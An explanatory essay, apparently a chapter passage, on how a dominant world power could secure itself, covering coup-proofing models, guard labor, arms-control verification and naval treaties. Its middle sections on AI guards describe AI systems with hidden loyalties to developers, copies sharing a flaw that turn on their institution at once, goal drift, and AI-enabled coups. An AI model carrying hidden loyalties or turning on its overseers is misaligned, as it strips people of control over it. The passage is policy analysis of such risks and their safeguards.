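McMahon and Slantchev illustrate the model with b = 0.25, c = 0.30 and a general sixteen times as competent as the ruler. With those values, their formulas give these forces:

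| Enemy's strength | Force the ruler would want if loyalty were certain | Largest force that stays loyal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

The ruler can have the army he wants when the enemy is strong. When the enemy is weaker, that army would seize power, so he has to limit it to 2.2, which lowers its chance of beating the enemy from 75 to 69 percent. Muammar Qaddafi, who faced only moderate threats for most of his 42 years in power, deliberately kept Libya's army weak. Saddam Hussein loosened his controls on the Iraqi army during the war with Iran, when the state's survival was at stake.

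If the ruler knows how strong the enemy is, he never suffers a coup in this model, because he can always choose a force small enough to stay loyal. In that sense the dilemma disappears, though the smaller force sometimes weakens his defense. The dilemma returns when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does, which is common, since assessing enemies is part of a general's job. Suppose the ruler thinks the enemy is probably weak and builds a force of 2.2. He is safe from a coup, but if the enemy is strong, his army has a 35 percent chance of winning instead of 50 percent. If he expects a strong enemy and builds a force close to 4, but the enemy is weak, the general attempts a coup and succeeds about four times in five.

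A new singleton would still have the army it built to beat its last rival, and that army might now turn on it. In the example, a general with a strength of 4 facing an enemy of the same strength expects 0.125 from serving and 0.10 from a coup. Once the enemy is gone, serving is worth 0.25 and a coup 0.50. To be safe, the ruler would have to cut the army by about 70 percent or enlarge the palace guard. With no enemy, the army can safely be only 1.2 times as strong as the guard, so the two would have to grow in proportion. The model assumes the palace guard is loyal, but in practice its commanders could also attempt a coup.

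The ruler could instead make service more rewarding. If b rises from 0.25 to 0.4, the largest safe army when there is no enemy grows from 1.2 to 2.3. If b and c together reach 1, the general never rebels. This helps explain why rulers recruit officers from favored groups, as South Africa did under apartheid, when only whites could serve in combat roles. A world power could also create a privileged military caste, but everyone outside it would have one more reason to rebel.

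McMahon and Slantchev argue that peace makes the information problem worse. During a war, the ruler and the general can both see how dangerous the enemy is. In peacetime all threats are hypothetical, so they expect the ruler's and general's estimates to drift further apart the longer the peace lasts, which should make coups more likely. They cite studies that found fewer coups during wars and international crises, but this evidence is indirect because the pattern has other possible explanations, such as officers having fewer opportunities to plot. If the mechanism is real, a singleton would face it permanently, since it couldn't disband its army while it had rebels or secret weapon-makers to worry about.

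### Able deputies and loyal ones

Rulers can also try to protect themselves by choosing mediocre subordinates. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argued in 2011 that a competent deputy is better at seeing how strong the ruler's enemies are, and so at judging when to betray the ruler. A less competent deputy is more loyal and costs less to keep loyal. The only reason not to hire a complete fool is that he would waste resources on enemies too weak to matter.

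McMahon and Slantchev disagree with the 2011 account. In their model, the ruler pays for resources but not for competence, so he does best to hire the ablest general and give him a smaller army. They also object that in the 2011 account a deputy's competence has no effect on whether he can defeat the enemy. Which view is right seems to depend on what the deputy is good at. A small budget limits a general who is good at winning battles, but it does little to limit a security chief who is good at knowing when the ruler is vulnerable. A singleton with no foreign armies to fight would rely more on security chiefs.

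In a later paper, Egorov and Sonin connect this choice to disastrous decisions such as Mao's Great Leap Forward. Repression reduces the threat to a ruler but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he cares even more about loyalty and less about competence. Better-informed subordinates then have no chance of stopping a terrible decision. To be secure, even a singleton that nobody can overthrow would need capable people who notice an epidemic or an approaching asteroid and are willing to report it.

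An army can also betray a ruler without staging a coup. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that it can decline to fight an uprising. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have less reason to save the old one, and Paine thinks this is the main reason dictators fear them. Some regimes have found a partial remedy. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, find that governments founded in rebellion are typically very durable, and they attribute this to power-sharing between the leader and the military commanders. Leaders had to delegate to commanders during the fighting, and that history makes later bargains believable. A world power that had won its position in a long war might start with the same advantage, but the advantage could fade once commanders who had not fought in the war took over.

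### Successors and outside examples

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was the main weakness of past totalitarian regimes, meaning those that tried to control nearly every part of life in order to remake human nature. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died and were very secure even while millions of their subjects starved. Later leaders changed the regimes. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave laborers, Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms ended in the country's collapse, and Deng Xiaoping moved China toward a market economy. Caplan concludes that these systems could have been sustained, but their new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them.

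This is an example of *value drift*, a gradual, unintended change in the goals of an institution or its agents. Caplan thinks the most important cause was probably the existence of freer countries. People there were visibly richer and happier, and senior party officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. A regime could isolate itself, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it would stop learning from others and fall behind, until foreign powers could remove it at little risk to themselves.

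A totalitarian world government would not face this choice because it would have no better-run neighbors, a point Bostrom also makes about a bad singleton. Caplan gives a 5 percent chance that such a government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate rises to 25 percent if the number of countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1 percent if the number does not fall. He admits that this involves a lot of guesswork, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. The 25 percent also combines the chance that a world government would become totalitarian with the chance that it would then last, so it does not measure how secure such a government would be once it existed.

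Foreign examples may not explain as much as Caplan suggests. Khrushchev readmitted many of Stalin's victims to the Communist Party, which suggests that officials' own experience of terror was another reason for the change. The officials of a world tyranny would have that experience too, but they would have no foreign examples to add to their doubts, and no foreign power could take advantage of their hesitation.

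Caplan believes better surveillance would not solve the succession problem, because the greatest danger comes from secret skeptics inside the ruling party who behave loyally until they are in charge. He thinks technologies that screen people's thoughts or genes, or that keep the ruler alive indefinitely, would do more to make tyranny permanent.

### What it costs to guard people

Most of the people who keep order rank far below generals and party chiefs. In *Guard Labor*, Bowles and Jayadev (2004) try to measure how much work goes into making people follow the rules. In an essay that Econlib quotes, they count police, soldiers, private security guards and others who protect property or impose discipline at work. They estimate that these people make up roughly one in four workers in the United States, which is four times the share in 1890 and more than twice Sweden's.

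Estimates of guard labor depend heavily on who is counted. A broad definition includes prisoners and workplace supervisors with disciplinary functions. In *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, Petach and Wilson (2024) count occupations devoted to getting work out of employees, and find that their share of the labor force grew from 19.5 percent in 1950 to 29.4 percent in 2017. A narrower comparison, reproduced by The Society Pages, covers only protective service workers in 16 countries in 2000. Of those countries, the United States had the most protective service workers per 10,000 workers and the highest income inequality.

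Much of this labor, such as making sure that nobody leaves work early, does not protect a government, so a quarter of the workforce would be a poor estimate of how much guarding a singleton would need. The differences between countries are more informative. Bowles and Jayadev argue that rules need little enforcement when people accept them or benefit from following them, as when everyone drives on the same side of the road. Much more enforcement can be needed when institutions rely on coercion, as in colonial regimes and very unequal economies. The association between inequality and guard labor doesn't prove that one causes the other, but a world power that treated its subjects better could probably spend less on watching them.

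Technology also changes the cost. In the 1980s, American trucking companies installed trip recorders, which showed how fast each truck had gone and how long it had stood idle, and their drivers slowed down. Drivers who owned their trucks had not needed watching, because they paid for their own fuel and repairs. Cheap monitoring removed this advantage, and they lost market share. Advanced AI might make monitoring much cheaper still. It might also provide guards who, like the owner-drivers, already want what their employer wants.

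### AI guards

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues propose that a dominant institution could give every job essential to its survival to AI systems that share its goals. An AI general with the same goals as the ruler would have no reason to seize power, so the ruler could safely give it an army of any size. The institution would also be safe from the passive disloyalty that Paine describes, because it would not depend on anyone who might refuse to act.

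This assumes that developers can reliably give AI systems the goals they intend, which Finnveden and colleagues call an unsolved problem. They think a dominant institution would only need to solve an easier version of it. Human-level AI would be enough, and the institution could use slow and expensive methods because it could ban competing systems. If nobody solves even this version, they expect AI systems with unintended goals to end up in charge.

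Supposing the first generation of guards is loyal, they suggest several ways to keep it that way:

- The institution could store its goals as complete digital minds, which can answer questions about situations that no written constitution anticipated. With enough copies in enough places, random damage would almost never corrupt most of them.
- For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original mind, one that has had no time to drift. Since the way someone describes a problem can influence the answer, it could give several copies different descriptions and compare their conclusions.
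- It could have many copies judge the same question and follow the majority.

Majority voting is very effective if the copies make mistakes independently. Suppose each errs 1 percent of the time. A majority of three is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 0.03 percent. For a majority vote of five, it is about 0.001 percent. Each additional pair of voters cuts the error rate roughly thirtyfold, another case of exponential returns, so perfect loyalty would seem to require few voters.

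Shared errors remove most of this gain. Suppose each copy still errs 1 percent of the time, but one time in a thousand a situation misleads all of them in the same way. Three copies are now wrong about 0.12 percent of the time and five copies about 0.10 percent, and a thousand copies would do no better. If every error is shared, the copies are wrong 1 percent of the time, however many there are.

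Copies of one AI system share a design and a training history, so they seem likely to share errors. Finnveden and colleagues recommend using votes among copies only as a safeguard against drift that is effectively random, and giving the voters slightly different backgrounds. Larger differences would help more, but systems built in very different ways might also disagree about what the goals mean. Copies with the same flaw could all turn on the institution at once without communicating, whereas human plotters have to find one another, keep the plot secret and persuade other units to join or at least stay out of it.

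### Can a guard learn without changing?

Error correction protects stored information from damage but, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prevent changes that occur when an undamaged mind learns something. Some AI systems might keep their goals separate from everything else they know. But human values seem to be a mix of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if AI systems are similar, any new experience could alter their goals a little. The meaning of a goal can also shift. A guard whose task is to preserve democracy may need to decide whether digital minds should vote, and its original instructions may not settle the question.

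Fresh copies could check the more experienced ones, but if they disagree, the experienced copy may have drifted, or it may have learned something that the fresh one would also accept if it knew as much. Finnveden and colleagues suggest looking for warning signs, such as a judgment that depends on the order in which a copy heard the arguments. If doubts remain, a cautious institution could avoid the troublesome idea or, in the extreme case, stop all progress in philosophy and technology.

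They conclude that, more likely than not, an institution could eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to. That seems plausible for an institution willing to stagnate, but it is harder to accept for one that keeps learning, because the checks depend on the original minds being right about which changes are mistakes.

### The cost of watching everyone

Finnveden and colleagues also estimate what it would cost to assign a loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting enough computing power to roughly match, or possibly exceed, a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's annual output at the time.

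However, the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the cost would fall to 1 percent of 2022 output in 11 to 37 years. Current hardware is approaching physical limits, which could slow the decline, but AI could also make the world much richer. The cost depends on the number of people, not their wealth, so it would become a smaller share of output as incomes grew. But if the population included many AI systems of doubtful loyalty, the number to watch could grow as fast as the economy.

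Finnveden and colleagues think the institution would need to do far less than watch everyone. It might only have to watch for people building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power or trying to leave its territory. AI systems more capable than their watchers would be a harder problem, and the institution might have to prohibit them. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about computer security, since centralized power might let one successful hack cause trouble everywhere.

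### Who commands the machines

An AI army that obeys its commander protects the commander, who may not be the ruler. A dictator who personally controls all the machines could be both. In a world republic, though, power is supposed to belong to the voters, and whoever instructs the machines would be like a general whose soldiers are much less likely to disobey.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people trying to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove that need. A head of state could openly deploy systems loyal to him personally. Developers could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that appear to serve the government. A small group could also gain exclusive access to AI capabilities useful for seizing power. Their proposed safeguards include auditing systems for hidden loyalties and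 spreading access among several parties, both of which again rely on people watching one another.

A world power could try to avoid this problem by having its machines serve a fixed constitution instead of a person. That would prevent anyone from ordering them to seize power, but also from correcting a mistake in the constitution. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution able to prevent every revolution could still let its population change the system by voting. The institution would then have to protect the voting from the people who run it.

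## When can rivals agree to stop arming?

A verified pact leaves its members independent, so none of them has to trust a world ruler or that ruler's guards. It could also save them most of what they spend on matching each other's arms. Yet states seldom make such agreements. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) puts world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion and observes that states arm mostly without agreed limits.

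### Why states miss a better bargain

War presents the same puzzle as arming. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1. A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A can expect 0.5 from war and B can expect 0.3, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) shows that such bargains exist under very broad conditions, because fighting destroys something the two sides could have shared. Explaining war between rational states therefore requires identifying what stops them from reaching such a bargain.

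Private information is one obstacle to agreement. Before Japan went to war with Russia in 1904, the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain that Russia would win. Japan could not correct them without revealing how it planned to fight, and Russia made no real concessions.

The other main obstacle is the *commitment problem*, the inability to make a promise credible when one would later gain by breaking it. Fearon's simplest example is two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to. In the territorial example, suppose that attacking first raises either side's chance of winning by 15 percentage points. A now expects 0.65 from a surprise attack and B expects 0.45. They would need a total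 of 1.1 to accept peace, but there is only 1 to divide. Fearon doubts that leaders often reason this way, even in July 1914, and thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

Growing power creates a more common version of the problem. In 1914 German leaders feared that Russia would soon be much more powerful. Russia could have promised to leave Austria's interests in the Balkans alone, but everyone knew that it would have little reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. A declining state in this position fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. It can fear them without thinking its rival unusually aggressive, since a state with ordinary aims would also use its new strength to ask for more.

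Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind growing rivals, the gunslingers' problem, and disputes over land that itself confers military strength, such as the Golan Heights. If war would destroy a fraction d of what is in dispute, and the rising side's chance of winning is about to grow by Δ, then a declining side that cares enough about the future will fight if

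Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of the value, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. An arms program is a deliberate shift in power, so a promise not to arm is hard to believe for the same reason.

Even when power is not shifting, the expense of arming can be a reason to attack, as in Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model. Using an earlier model of arms spending, Powell finds that at least one patient state prefers to fight if war would destroy a smaller share of resources than both sides' arms consume each period. In 1953, President Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but feared that paying for deterrence indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. A pact that reduced arms spending would remove one reason for war.

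### A deal without inspectors

Monitoring often fails to solve the commitment problem, and Coe and Vaynman built a model to find out why. In principle, a state can prove that it isn't arming by letting its rival inspect it. If the rival would notice cheating at once and respond, cheating gains nothing, so neither side has to trust the other or know what the other ultimately wants.

In the model, A is a state that may monitor and B is a state that may arm. They are dividing something worth 1 in every period, indefinitely. Each period runs as follows:

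1. A either offers B a share or takes costly action, such as an attack or an arms buildup of its own. Costly action ends the bargaining.
2. B decides whether to admit monitors, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to invest in arms. An investment may or may not succeed, and everyone can see a success immediately.
4. At the start of the next period, A receives a signal. If B invested, the signal may reveal it, and is more likely to do so if B has admitted monitors. It never accuses B falsely.

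Each side's payoff is the sum of its shares, with later periods counting for less. If the two end up in conflict, B does best when it has new arms. Without new arms, B does at least as well if it kept monitors out as if it let them in, because monitors may have learned things that help A fight.

If there is no deal, B arms and keeps monitors out, and A either tolerates this or responds with force or arms of its own. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that B's secrecy is meant to hide whatever else A might learn, not the arming itself, which A fully expects.

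Under a deal, A gives B a better share for as long as it detects no cheating. B may be able to stay closed, leaving A to rely on spies, intercepted messages and satellites. Such a deal is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The letters have new meanings here:

- δ is how much the next period counts relative to the present one.
- λ is the chance that one period's investment in arms succeeds.
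- τ is the chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded.
- S is what the deal saves the two sides together, compared with having no deal.
- k is the cost of one period's investment.
- W is what B can expect once it has new arms.
- V is what B can expect if A catches it and the deal ends.

The right side is B's expected gain from cheating for one period. The left side is the most A can make B lose for cheating, which is the whole saving from the deal multiplied by the chance that A discovers the cheating. A discovers it if the investment succeeds, or if the investment fails and A notices.

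Suppose δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.05, S = 1 and W − V = 4. With this δ, everything the two states are dividing is worth 10 in total, so S = 1 means failing to agree wastes a tenth of it. The right side is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.31 and the left side is 0.09 + 0.81τ, so the deal holds if τ is at least 0.22/0.81, or about 27 percent. A can miss nearly three-quarters of violations and still deter B, because B has much to lose and only a small chance of quick success.

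The requirement depends heavily on what B could gain. If W − V falls from 4 to 2, A needs to detect only about 5 percent. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, since a few hidden bombs matter much less to a rival that already has a hundred. The requirement also depends on speed, and rises to 68 percent if λ doubles to 0.2.

### When inspections reveal too much

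If A's own intelligence is inadequate, B can invite inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspectors could learn nothing except whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. This depends on their assumption that periods are short, so B can do little arming before A reacts. In the example above, once λ exceeds about 0.26, B would cheat even if A were certain to notice. Inspections cannot prevent *breakout*, a rapid move from compliance to a decisive advantage, if the move is faster than any response.

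Inspectors usually learn more than whether a state is arming. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also sees where its fuel is and how well its guards do their job. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. The inspected state, B, has to be open enough for its rival, A, to catch cheating, but not so open that A would rather use what it has learned to attack. Their condition for avoiding such an attack is that A's gain from exploiting B's openness, plus B's gain from expelling the inspectors and arming, must not exceed the total there is to divide.

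The two requirements can be incompatible, as in the following example. It keeps the values above and assumes that conflict with a closed B would be worth 7.5 to A and 1.5 to B, while a newly armed B could expect 5.5. B will be safe as long as inspections do not raise A's value from conflict above about 8.16. Without inspections, A's spies detect 10 percent of violations. Inspections can raise this figure, but each additional ten percentage points also shifts some of the value of a conflict from B to A.

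| Value shifted from B to A per ten points of detection | Detection A needs | Most detection B can safely allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 76% |
| 0.3 | 36% | 32% |

No deal is possible in the last row, because B could safely let A detect only 32 percent of violations and A needs to detect 36 percent. A's requirement rises down the table because B can expect less from a conflict once A has learned more about B. V falls while S stays the same, so B has more to gain from new arms.

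How much an inspection gives away depends partly on the weapon and partly on the country. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors can verify a ban on making nuclear explosive material without needing access to much else. A ban on turning that material into bombs would be harder to verify, because the work is small and quick, looks like ordinary explosives testing, and could take place at many military bases. Inspections also reveal less about a state with a free press and civilian-owned factories, where more is already public, than about one that hides its economy, its corruption and its quarrels inside the army.

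### Iraq after 1991

After the Gulf War, UN inspectors tried to verify that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States could not confirm the suspension by its own means. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear program before the war, and most of its biological program became known only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

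Thorough inspections could have settled the matter, but they were dangerous for Saddam. The United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office that hid the weapons programs also protected Saddam, and he lived in the palaces large enough to conceal weapons work. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

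Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The claim about inspections is well supported, but the claim about the war assumes that American leaders would have settled for disarmament and left Saddam in power, which is less certain given how hard they had tried to remove him.

### Battleships and armies between the wars

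Between the world wars, the great powers discussed limits on all kinds of forces but agreed only on navies. Their main success was the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, signed by the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had opened the conference by offering to scrap ships his country was still building. These included six battle cruisers and seven battleships, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

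The treaty, printed in the Foreign Relations of the United States volume *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers that were then the measure of naval power. The limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with few exceptions no member could begin a new one for ten years. Members had to tell one another when they laid the keel of a replacement and how large it would be, but the treaty provided for no inspectors.

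It did not need any, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and resembled nothing in civilian use. The British Admiralty thought inspection of ship numbers and gun sizes "clearly unnecessary," and a French delegate said it was difficult to lay a keel without the whole world knowing. Spies could miss a modest excess in tonnage, but that would not decide a war. In the model's terms, λ was very low and τ was high even without B's help.

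Armies and air forces, by contrast, could expand quickly. A country with conscription could call up trained men within weeks, and a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspection could have dealt with this, since Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought the supervision had worked. France would not consider limiting land or air forces without similar supervision.

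Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed how weak it was. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. France, though friendly, was one of the governments Britain most wanted to keep from finding out. Britain had promised under the Treaty of Locarno to defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that inspections would show France that the promise was empty. The United States did not want Japan to learn about its defenses in the Philippines.

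The powers could have avoided the need for inspectors by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, because a mechanized army would then have been slower to assemble and easier to spot. Coe and Vaynman mention this option and its obvious drawback, the loss of civilian vehicles.

### The Cold War

American and Soviet officials saw from the start that inspections could expose military secrets. A 1951 CIA report stated that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but carry a greater "risk of sensitive disclosures by the US." A 1959 Soviet disarmament proposal raised the same problem. That year the Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect, which suggests that it did not object to inspectors as such.

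Coe and Vaynman compare two similar negotiations with different results. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on the number of missiles and bombers, with inspectors to verify it. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own missile plants either. By 1972 satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines, and the two governments signed the SALT I agreement without inspections. Because satellites could count launchers but not missiles, the agreement limited launchers. This fits the theory well, but the comparison isn't clean, because the Soviet Union also objected that the 1964 freeze would have kept it in second place.

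The trade-off eased in the negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles. These missiles traveled on mobile launchers that could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify the ban. The United States first asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere," then realized that it could not accept them itself. Negotiators solved part of the problem by limiting the inspections to one production facility and designing a sensor for its exit that could tell a banned missile from a permitted one without revealing how the permitted one worked. Soviet political leaders also concluded that their generals were objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country.

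Coe and Vaynman calculate that arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure counts the whole of each race in which the trade-off appeared at some point, so the spending the trade-off caused could be far lower. Coe and Vaynman also chose the cases for their variety, so the cases don't show how common the problem is elsewhere. Public statements about secrecy deserve particular caution because, according to the appendix, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have tolerated, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame. The private British and American documents are better evidence because their writers had less reason to posture.

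### Other reasons for failure

Many accounts of the Cold War blame domestic politics for failures of arms control, since American hawks repeatedly opposed agreements they thought the Soviet Union could evade. Coe and Vaynman reply that if monitoring had been safe, the two governments could have satisfied the hawks by adopting whatever monitoring the most suspicious faction demanded. Such monitoring would satisfy people who oppose a treaty because they fear cheating, but not those who profit from making weapons, since they lose more when both sides obey the treaty.

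Governments may also use negotiations to get ahead. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as three distinct aims. Britain and the United States gained an advantage through the Washington treaty, which held Japan to six tons of capital ships for every ten of theirs. Coe and Vaynman respond that even a government seeking superiority should want it as cheaply as possible, and could offer its rival a deal that preserved its lead. But such a deal requires both sides to agree on who would win an unrestricted arms race. Their model assumes that they do, since the only thing A doesn't know is whether B is arming. If each side expects to come out ahead, as Russia did in 1904, even perfect monitoring would not produce a deal that satisfies both.

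The evidence on stability is mixed. Maurer interprets the Washington treaty, which also froze fortifications on many Pacific islands, as an attempt to make attack difficult there. Coe and Vaynman found little evidence in the conference records that states chose to limit offensive weapons in particular. Each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

Another explanation, suggested by the security dilemma, is that states cannot agree because they doubt each other's aims. In Coe and Vaynman's model, such doubts do not prevent agreement once monitoring is good enough, and the historical record gives some support for this. Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that rivals have signed agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. The Soviet Union broke the SALT II agreement by encrypting missile test data it had promised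 to share, yet the United States still signed the 1987 treaty with it. Signing a new treaty after a known violation is also hard to explain with the model, in which detected cheating ends the deal.

But some aims rule out agreement. Powell observes that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted, because it learned that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Better information about a rival can therefore end the search for a bargain as well as help it.

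If the trade-off is the main obstacle, a neutral inspector might remove it by reporting only whether a state has complied. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this kind of work. Both sides have to trust the inspector to report violations and keep everything else secret. The CIA's use of UN inspection teams in Iraq to gather intelligence shows why a government might doubt that.

### Effort moves to other weapons

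Even a successful pact may do little to lower states' demand for security if it covers only one kind of weapon. States want strength relative to their rivals, and a limit on battleships leaves them free to seek it through other weapons.

The contest model gives a rough size for the problem. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 at stake, with m = 1. They can buy battleships or cruisers, which are smaller, faster warships, and a unit spent on cruisers adds only half as much strength as a unit spent on battleships. Without a pact, each spends 250 on battleships. With a cap on battleships, they buy cruisers until more are no longer worth the price, which happens when each side's total strength equals what 125 units spent on battleships would provide.

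| Limit on battleship spending | Cruiser spending | Total per side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 250 |
| 125 | 0 | 125 |
| 50 | 150 | 200 |
| 10 | 230 | 240 |

A moderate limit halves spending, while a very strict one saves almost nothing because the rivals still want the same strength and have to buy it in a less efficient form. A limit of 10 would prevent substitution only if cruisers were at most one twenty-fifth as effective as battleships. The example shows why the strictest limit on a weapon does not necessarily reduce spending the most. It simply adds the strength of the two types of ship together, although real cruisers can patrol trade routes that battleships cannot cover.

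Something like this happened after the Washington treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of capital ships and aircraft carriers. The treaty limited other warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each, but did not limit how many a navy could build. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, no navy was then willing to build cruisers below this limit, and a competition in such ships followed. The publisher's account of *Warships After Washington* describes a decade in which battleship construction nearly stopped and large cruisers became more important.

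Britain had helped to create its own difficulty. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, it thought it needed seventy cruisers to police its empire but could not afford that many at the new standard size. Seventy ships of 10,000 tons would have totaled 700,000 tons, a third more than its whole allowance of capital ships. At a conference in Geneva in 1927, the United States proposed extending the battleship ratios to smaller vessels, with a limit of about 250,000 tons of cruisers. The naval history blog Naval Gazing (2019) notes that this matched what the United States already intended to build. Britain wanted more cruisers, but smaller ones. The talks failed, and Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, calls that year the low point of relations between the two countries.

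The London Naval Treaty of 1930 finally capped cruisers. The figures for heavy and light cruisers in EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* add up to 323,500 tons for the United States, 339,000 for Britain and 208,850 for Japan. The American total was well above the country's own proposal three years earlier. Each country got a mix that suited it, with more heavy cruisers for the American battle fleet and more light ones for the British Empire.

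Under the naval treaties, the powers still spent less on large warships for over a decade, and Hall credits the system with letting Britain give up naval supremacy to the United States with very little friction. But Hall also concludes that the system failed to stop naval rivalry and broke down partly because it did not cover every region or every type of weapon. Closing those gaps would have meant limiting aircraft, reservists and stocks of war material as well as ships. Verifying such limits would have required each government to admit the inspectors that Britain refused.

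## Can a pact outlast changes in technology and politics?

The naval treaties lasted for over a decade partly because a battleship took years to build, so no member could gain much by cheating for a few months. When weapons can be built faster, members have less time to discover a violation, agree that it is one, and respond before the violator gains a decisive advantage. They also have to be willing to respond, and to change the terms when one of them grows stronger.

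### Breakout time and response time

Suppose two rivals have agreed to limit missiles, and a cheat would need 24 months to build enough for a decisive advantage. The other side takes three months to notice, three to decide what to do, and twelve to build missiles of its own, so it finishes with six months to spare. Now suppose that new technology halves the breakout time:

| Situation | Detect | Decide | Respond | Total (months) | Breakout (months) | Result |
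|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 3 | 3 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 6 to spare |
| Faster breakout | 3 | 3 | 12 | 18 | 12 | 6 too late |
| Faster breakout, instant detection | 0 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 3 too late |
| Faster breakout, factories on standby | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 2 to spare |

Better inspection alone cannot save this pact, because deciding to respond and rebuilding already take longer than the breakout. Standby factories can save it by speeding up the rebuilding, but their owner has to pay for them even if nobody ever cheats, and could use them to break out quickly itself.

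If both sides can build equally fast, the cheat's lead is whatever it builds before the other side detects the cheating and decides to respond. That lead matters less when the pact allows more arms. In the contest model with m = 1 and 1,000 at stake for each side, suppose both agree to hold 10 units of arms. A cheat that adds 10 a month and gets a four-month start has 50 units against 10, and would win five fights in six. If they had agreed on 100 each, the same start would give it 140 against 100, and it would win 58 percent of the time. The higher limit leaves more time to respond, but it saves each side 150 instead of 240.

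How long a government takes to decide how to respond to a violation depends more on politics than on sensors, since it may prefer to overlook the violation or may want the pact to end. The Soviet Union broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defenses against missiles, by building a forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk. It later corrected the violation, and the treaty survived. In *No Losers*, Perkovich argues that cheating can be a sign that the balance of power has shifted since the signing. A member that the old terms now disadvantage will start to consider cheating or leaving. Perkovich thinks Russia may have seen the 1987 missile treaty as disadvantageous when it deployed a banned missile.

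Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, and the United States to leave them. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and later from the nuclear deal with Iran, although Perkovich says that Russia and Iran were complying at the time. If they were, faster detection of violations would not have saved either agreement.

### The end of New START

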